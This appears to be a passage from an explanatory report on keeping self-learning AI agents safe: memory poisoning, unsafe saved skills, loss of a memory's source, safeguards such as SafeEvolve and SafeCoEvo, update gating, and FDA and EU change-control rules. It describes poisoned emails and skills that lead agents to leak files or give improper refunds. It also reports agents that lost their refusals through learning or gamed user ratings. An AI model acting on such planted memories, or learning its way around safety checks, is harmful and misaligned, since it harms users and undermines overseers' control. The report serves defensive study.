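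The Frontier Model Forum's brief followed in June. It agrees that companies should restrict what an agent can reach, and adds that they shouldn't rely on detecting attacks. The two documents differ mainly in emphasis, with the agencies putting containment first and the Forum asking companies to weigh security against usefulness. The agencies' priorities make more sense for a new agent with access to anything important, since nobody yet knows how it will fail there. But the Forum's concern for usefulness is also justified, because permission checks didn't protect the Claude Code users who switched them off.

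The Frontier Model Forum divides the work roughly as follows:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of the model or agent | Anticipate how people will use it, train it to resist prompt injection, and build in safeguards for memory and tools |
| Deployer, such as an employer | Run it in a sandbox, restrict its permissions, monitor it and keep logs |
| User | Choose suitable tasks, and grant and withdraw access with the risks in mind |

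The governments' guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Addressing organisations is sensible because the approval experiment suggests that users can't reliably catch dangerous actions one at a time, whereas developers and deployers can set safe defaults that work even when the user isn't paying attention. According to OpenAI, a provider that runs an agent takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service, but the customer organisation still decides which data the agent can reach and when it needs approval.

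## How can memory and learning be kept within tested limits?

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but a saved note or a weight change can alter what it tries to do later. For example, the travel company's agent might read a hotel's email saying that refunds for its guests no longer need a manager's approval, and save this as a fact. The company can still prevent an improper refund by checking the note when the agent saves it, retrieves it or acts on it, or by deleting it in time.

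*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, found that research concentrates on the earlier checks. Few studies test whether a repair reaches everything a bad entry has influenced, or whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

### Deciding what to save

Lin and colleagues propose that the system admit an entry to memory only after authenticating its source and confirming that the source has permission to write there. If only managers can set refund rules, the hotel's email fails this check. Screening the content is weaker, and Lin and colleagues cite a study in which plain false statements got past it. Giving less weight to untrusted sources could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

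Saved procedures need especially close checks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the same leak. The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 later did harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests.

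Their safeguard, SafeEvolve, uses a model to score each new skill for risk and mark the dangerous parts. A second step can delete or narrow those parts but can't add text. The edited version replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. If the edit fails, the original skill enters the library with a warning attached, so SafeEvolve reduces the number of unsafe skills but doesn't keep them all out.

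Some skills are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Chen and colleagues describe ChainGuard, which examines each new skill together with those already installed. It reduced the success rate of attacks that split a harmful procedure across three skills from 69.0% to 22.5%, while the share of harmless workflows that passed fell from 99.7% to 99.5%.

### Keeping facts apart from instructions

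If an agent's note says only "refunds for this hotel need no approval", nobody can tell that the claim came from the hotel rather than a manager. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of the source *authority collapse* and measures it with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it directly, and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the action, such as a third party's report. A later request should lead to the action only in the first case.

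The researchers tested seven ways of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories implied more authority than their source had. The other one avoided this error only because it saved no claims from unauthorised sources. When agents received memories with the source removed, they took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases on average.

The proposed remedy stores a label with each memory. A model identifies the message that supports the claim in the memory, and software sets the label according to whether the user, the assistant or a tool supplied that message. A claim from a tool can still inform an answer, but it can't trigger a protected action without the user's approval. In a test of the whole process, labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while success on permitted tasks went from 39.7% to 40.0%. Writing the source into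 the memory in ordinary words helped less.

This is the best published evidence here that a memory can carry facts without carrying instructions. But even with zero failures in 350 cases, the true failure rate could be about 0.9%, and possibly more, because the cases came from only 50 original conversations. The agents also failed most of the permitted tasks with or without labels, and a label can't help when the system never saved the fact or can't find it.

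### Separate stores and shared memories

A system must also control who can retrieve each memory. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which a system searched all users' memories together and gave one person's entries to another. Separate stores for each user, a search filter based on each entry's owner, or an ownership check on the search results could each prevent this. Separate stores are the safest default because even a faulty search would find only that user's data.

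Keeping users' memories separate prevents them from benefiting from each other's experience, but pooling everything can lower performance and raise costs. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a mixed stream of 398 tasks, including database queries, poker and customer service for a bank. Their system divided past experience into groups and chose a suitable form of memory for each. Compared with one shared history, it raised scores by 15% to 30% of the maximum and cut estimated costs by 65% to 72%. Dividing the histories accounted for at least about three quarters of the improvement, depending on the model. The system grouped experience by type of task, not by user, so the result concerns usefulness and cost rather than privacy.

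A system can review a private memory before sharing it with colleagues it would help. MAPLE-Guard checks entries when an agent saves or retrieves them, when they move from a private store to a shared one, and when another agent reuses them. Chen and colleagues report that it reduced the attack success rate from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% on another. The tests measured how well it blocked attacks, but not whether it could repair copies that had already spread.

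A reviewer could also require support from several independent sources before approving a skill. In one small trial, such a check blocked all 25 poisoned skills whose evidence came from a single group of related records. Coordinated attackers could imitate independent sources, so the number of sources is useful evidence but not proof. The reviewer also has to consider whether everyone who receives a skill should be allowed to use it. A procedure for exporting customer records may be suitable for the accounts department but not for every travel agent.

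### Warning the agent about its own memory

Shao and colleagues, whose experiments showed that learning can weaken refusals, also tested simple remedies. For memory, they told the agent that its notes were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. For the automatically optimised workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety at the step that combines the drafts. The table gives the share of unsafe results.

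| Test | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code from an agent with memory | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Shortcuts learned from good ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Harmful code from an optimised workflow | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The warnings removed between a fifth and three eighths of the increase. They do not seem to have made the coding agent less useful. It solved 46% of 50 software problems without memory and 60% with memory, both with and without the warning. The sample is small, but the warnings are worth using even though most of the increase remains.

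A warning worked better when agents were about to turn public code into tools. Shao and colleagues told them to assess each project first and refuse it if it seemed unsafe. Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. The researchers also recommend scanning each new tool for flaws and checking it again before using it for a different task, but they didn't test this.

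### How much useful memory the safeguards remove

SafeEvolve keeps checking skills after saving them. It prioritizes skills with high estimated usefulness and low risk, counts harmful results against every skill the agent retrieved, and retires a skill when the evidence passes a threshold. Mao and colleagues compared it with other safeguards on the agent OpenClaw, using two methods for learning skills. The table converts their percentages for the new session into counts out of 150 tasks.

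| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 80 |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging only usefulness | 12 | 108 |
| ClawKeeper, a set of safety skills, plug-ins and a separate monitor | 11 | 89 |
| A rule-based plug-in from the company Adversa AI | 7 | 90 |
| SafeEvolve | 6 | 61 |
| SafeEvolve-UP, a version that protects useful skills | 8 | 78 |

While the agent was learning, SafeEvolve kept useful work within 0.4 percentage points of the unprotected agent's, which is the result the paper's summary emphasises. In the new session, however, the agent with SafeEvolve completed 19 fewer useful tasks than the unprotected agent. With the rule-based plug-in, the agent completed 29 more useful tasks than with SafeEvolve and produced only one more harmful result. On these figures, the plug-in, which is the simpler safeguard, is the better choice, although one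 harmful result is too small a difference to establish which is safer.

Permanently retiring skills seems to be the main reason the agent completes fewer useful tasks. When the researchers turned retirement off, the agent completed 91 useful tasks instead of 61, but the number of tasks with harm rose from six to eight. SafeEvolve-UP puts a suspect skill in quarantine before retiring it, so the skill can return if the suspicion was wrong. It also tries each edited skill on a few harmless tasks before replacing the original.

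Expiry dates suit facts with a natural end, such as a discount that lasts until March. Deleting the entries an agent uses least is riskier. Lin and colleagues warn that a rule based on recent or frequent use can keep a hostile entry that the agent often retrieves and discard legitimate ones.

### Deleting a record and removing a lesson

Deleting the hotel's email doesn't delete a refund procedure that the agent has already built from it. In SkillJack, an attack study that Chen and colleagues cite, 80% of attacks that worked through a skill still worked after the researchers deleted the poisoned records behind it. A system therefore needs to record which memories came from which sources.

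LinEra, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, records every source that was visible when it wrote a memory. Deleting a source makes all the memories that depended on it unreadable, so how much useful memory this destroys depends on how the system writes summaries. In tests on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session. It erased only 3.8% when each covered four turns. If the deleted turns are random, the chance that a four-turn summary depends on at least one of them is

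$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%,$$

which is close to the measured figure. With session summaries, the score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. With the shorter ones, it fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Short summaries therefore gave slightly better answers to begin with and lost much less after a deletion.

A rollback restores the whole store to an earlier state. This removes any bad entries added since then, including those nobody has found, but it also removes the useful ones. It could also bring back private information that a user has deleted. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored store to respect later deletions and changes in access. A rollback also doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already paid.

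After a deletion, the company should test whether the information is gone. The agent may still have it in an active plan or fetch the same document again through a tool. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of deletion, because the information may survive in a summary that the search didn't return.

People can't read or delete a lesson in the weights as they can with text, so to remove it the company has to restore a clean checkpoint and retrain, or train the model to stop showing the behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that a behaviour removed by training may return when someone words a request differently or after further training. A cautious company could keep new lessons as text at first and train the model on them only after they have proved safe in use.

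### Safeguards that learn

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model that does the work frozen and lets the safeguards around it learn. After each task, the system updates its written safety instructions, notes, skills and permission rules. Less often, it retrains a small guard model that judges whether each action is safe. The training penalises the guard for blocking safe actions, and more heavily for allowing dangerous ones.

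Across 1,024 tasks, 14.0% ended unsafely with SafeCoEvo, compared with 24.1% with the best rival system. The agent also completed more tasks, 76.1% compared with 63.9%. When the researchers kept all of SafeCoEvo's safeguards fixed, 28.4% of tasks ended unsafely and the agent completed 43.8%. When they updated only the written parts of the safeguards, 18.0% ended unsafely and the agent completed 75.2%, so most of the benefit came from rules that people can read and edit.

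The improvements carried over to 300 new tasks on which the system did no further learning. With the written updates alone, 7.7% of these tasks ended unsafely. Retraining the guard once, after 512 tasks, left this rate unchanged, but training it on experience from all 1,024 tasks lowered it to 5.7%.

The main weakness is that the system received the benchmarks' assessment after every task. A company rarely gets such reliable feedback, and the service agent in Shao and colleagues' study learned from user ratings to give improper refunds. SafeCoEvo's safeguards could also learn the wrong behavior from misleading feedback. Because the safeguards change too, a company would need to test them after updates, as it does the agent.

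### Why one overall score isn't enough

A company whose model learns by updating its weights can save each version as a numbered checkpoint and release only those that pass its tests, as Cursor does with Composer. Users stay on the last version that passed, though how much this protects them depends on what the tests measure.

An average score can hide a loss of safety. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, self-training improved all five of the smaller Coder model's scores in coding and mathematics. Its score on one set of maths problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. But its refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. An equally weighted average of the five scores and the refusal rate would still have risen, from 33.9 to 38.8. A company that relied on this average to approve updates would have released a model that had almost stopped refusing these requests.

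Compression can cause similar problems. Lin and colleagues cite experiments that used lower precision to store a model's internal record of the text it had read. This changed which requests the model refused, even when there was little change in perplexity, an average measure of how well it predicts text.

### Limits on distance from the tested version

Another safeguard limits how far a model can move from the version that people tested. Cheng and colleagues do this for their guard by adding a penalty to its training objective:

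$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term rewards good verdicts and limits the size of each update. The second, the KL divergence, measures how much the current guard's verdicts differ from the original guard's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the comparison is always with the original guard, the penalty also reflects changes that build up over many small updates.

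This measure is an average over inputs, so it can miss a narrow change. Suppose a model uses two harmless phrasings equally often, and an update makes it use one of them 51% of the time on every input. The divergence is about 0.0002. Now suppose a different update lowers the model's chance of refusing one dangerous kind of request from 99% to 1%. The divergence on those requests is about 4.5, but if they make up one input in 100,000, the average is 0.000045, less than a quarter of the average for the harmless update.

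Distance between the weights themselves can be even more misleading. An update could move each of a model's 8 billion weights by 0.0001, in directions whose effects cancel out and leave its answers almost unchanged. The total distance would be $0.0001 \times \sqrt{8 \times 10^9}$, or about 8.9. Another update might disable a refusal by changing one weight by 0.5, a distance about 18 times smaller. Real refusals rarely depend on a single weight, but the same problem arises whenever a small change affects an important mechanism.

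A limit on distance from the original version can prevent large, general changes. To prevent narrow changes, a company needs a separate limit for each behaviour it must keep. Chen and colleagues propose giving every version the same set of safety questions and measuring how far its decisions have moved from the original's. This measures how much the decisions have changed but not whether they have improved, so someone has to review the answers that differ.

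### When to pause learning

An automatic pause stops further updates when a test result crosses a limit, and returns users to the last approved checkpoint while people investigate. The limit has to allow for random variation in test results. Suppose the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the company tests each checkpoint on 400 such requests chosen at random. If the company pauses learning whenever the measured refusal rate falls below 93%, an unchanged model will trigger a pause in about 3% of tests, or roughly once a week at Composer's fastest pace. A real fall to 92% would trigger a pause only about three quarters of the time.

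With 4,000 requests per test, there would be almost no false pauses, and the company would detect the same fall about 99% of the time. Large tests of a few critical behaviours are therefore more useful for this purpose than small tests of many. If an agent has a memory store, a pause should also block new entries to shared memory, because changes to the agent's notes can change its behaviour even when the model is frozen.

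### Approving a range of change in advance

Regulators have a related problem. Requiring a new approval for every update would leave a system little room to learn, but an approval that covered any update would mean little. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with *predetermined change control plans*. Under a law from December 2022, a manufacturer can submit such a plan together with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

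In its guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan, set out how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the program still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set and gives no more false alarms than before. Teaching it to find tumours would fall outside the plan because it would change the program's intended use.

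The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as the recruiter's system for scoring CVs. Providers must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements, and a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15(4) requires providers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A recruitment system might create this kind of feedback loop by learning from the careers of the people it had recommended, because it would have no data on how the rejected candidates would have done.

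These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. An ordinary chat assistant doesn't become high-risk just because it has a memory, so many systems in use today would fall outside both articles.

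### Do such plans work for general assistants?

Doctors can find out whether a stroke detector's answers were right, but most uses of a general assistant have no agreed measure of success. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't predict every way people will use their models, which makes testing before release a less effective safeguard. On this view, a company can't describe an assistant's future changes well enough for anyone to approve them.

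A plan can limit the kinds of change without predicting every answer. An assistant's plan might let it save facts and preferences for one user, but require new tests before it shares a skill, gains a tool or changes its weights. The plan could also set a minimum refusal rate that applies whatever the assistant learns. A company that uses a general model for one job can write a narrower plan for that job. This fits Goemans and colleagues' proposal to keep tests of the model and add rules for the systems built on it and the organisations that provide them.

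The reply is persuasive about permissions and weights, which a company can control and record, but weaker about ordinary notes. Almost any plan would allow bland advice about household chores, yet agents that stored such advice carried out more dangerous instructions. A plan for a general assistant would therefore have to test behaviour that the permitted changes aren't supposed to affect, using the kinds of memory that build up in real use.
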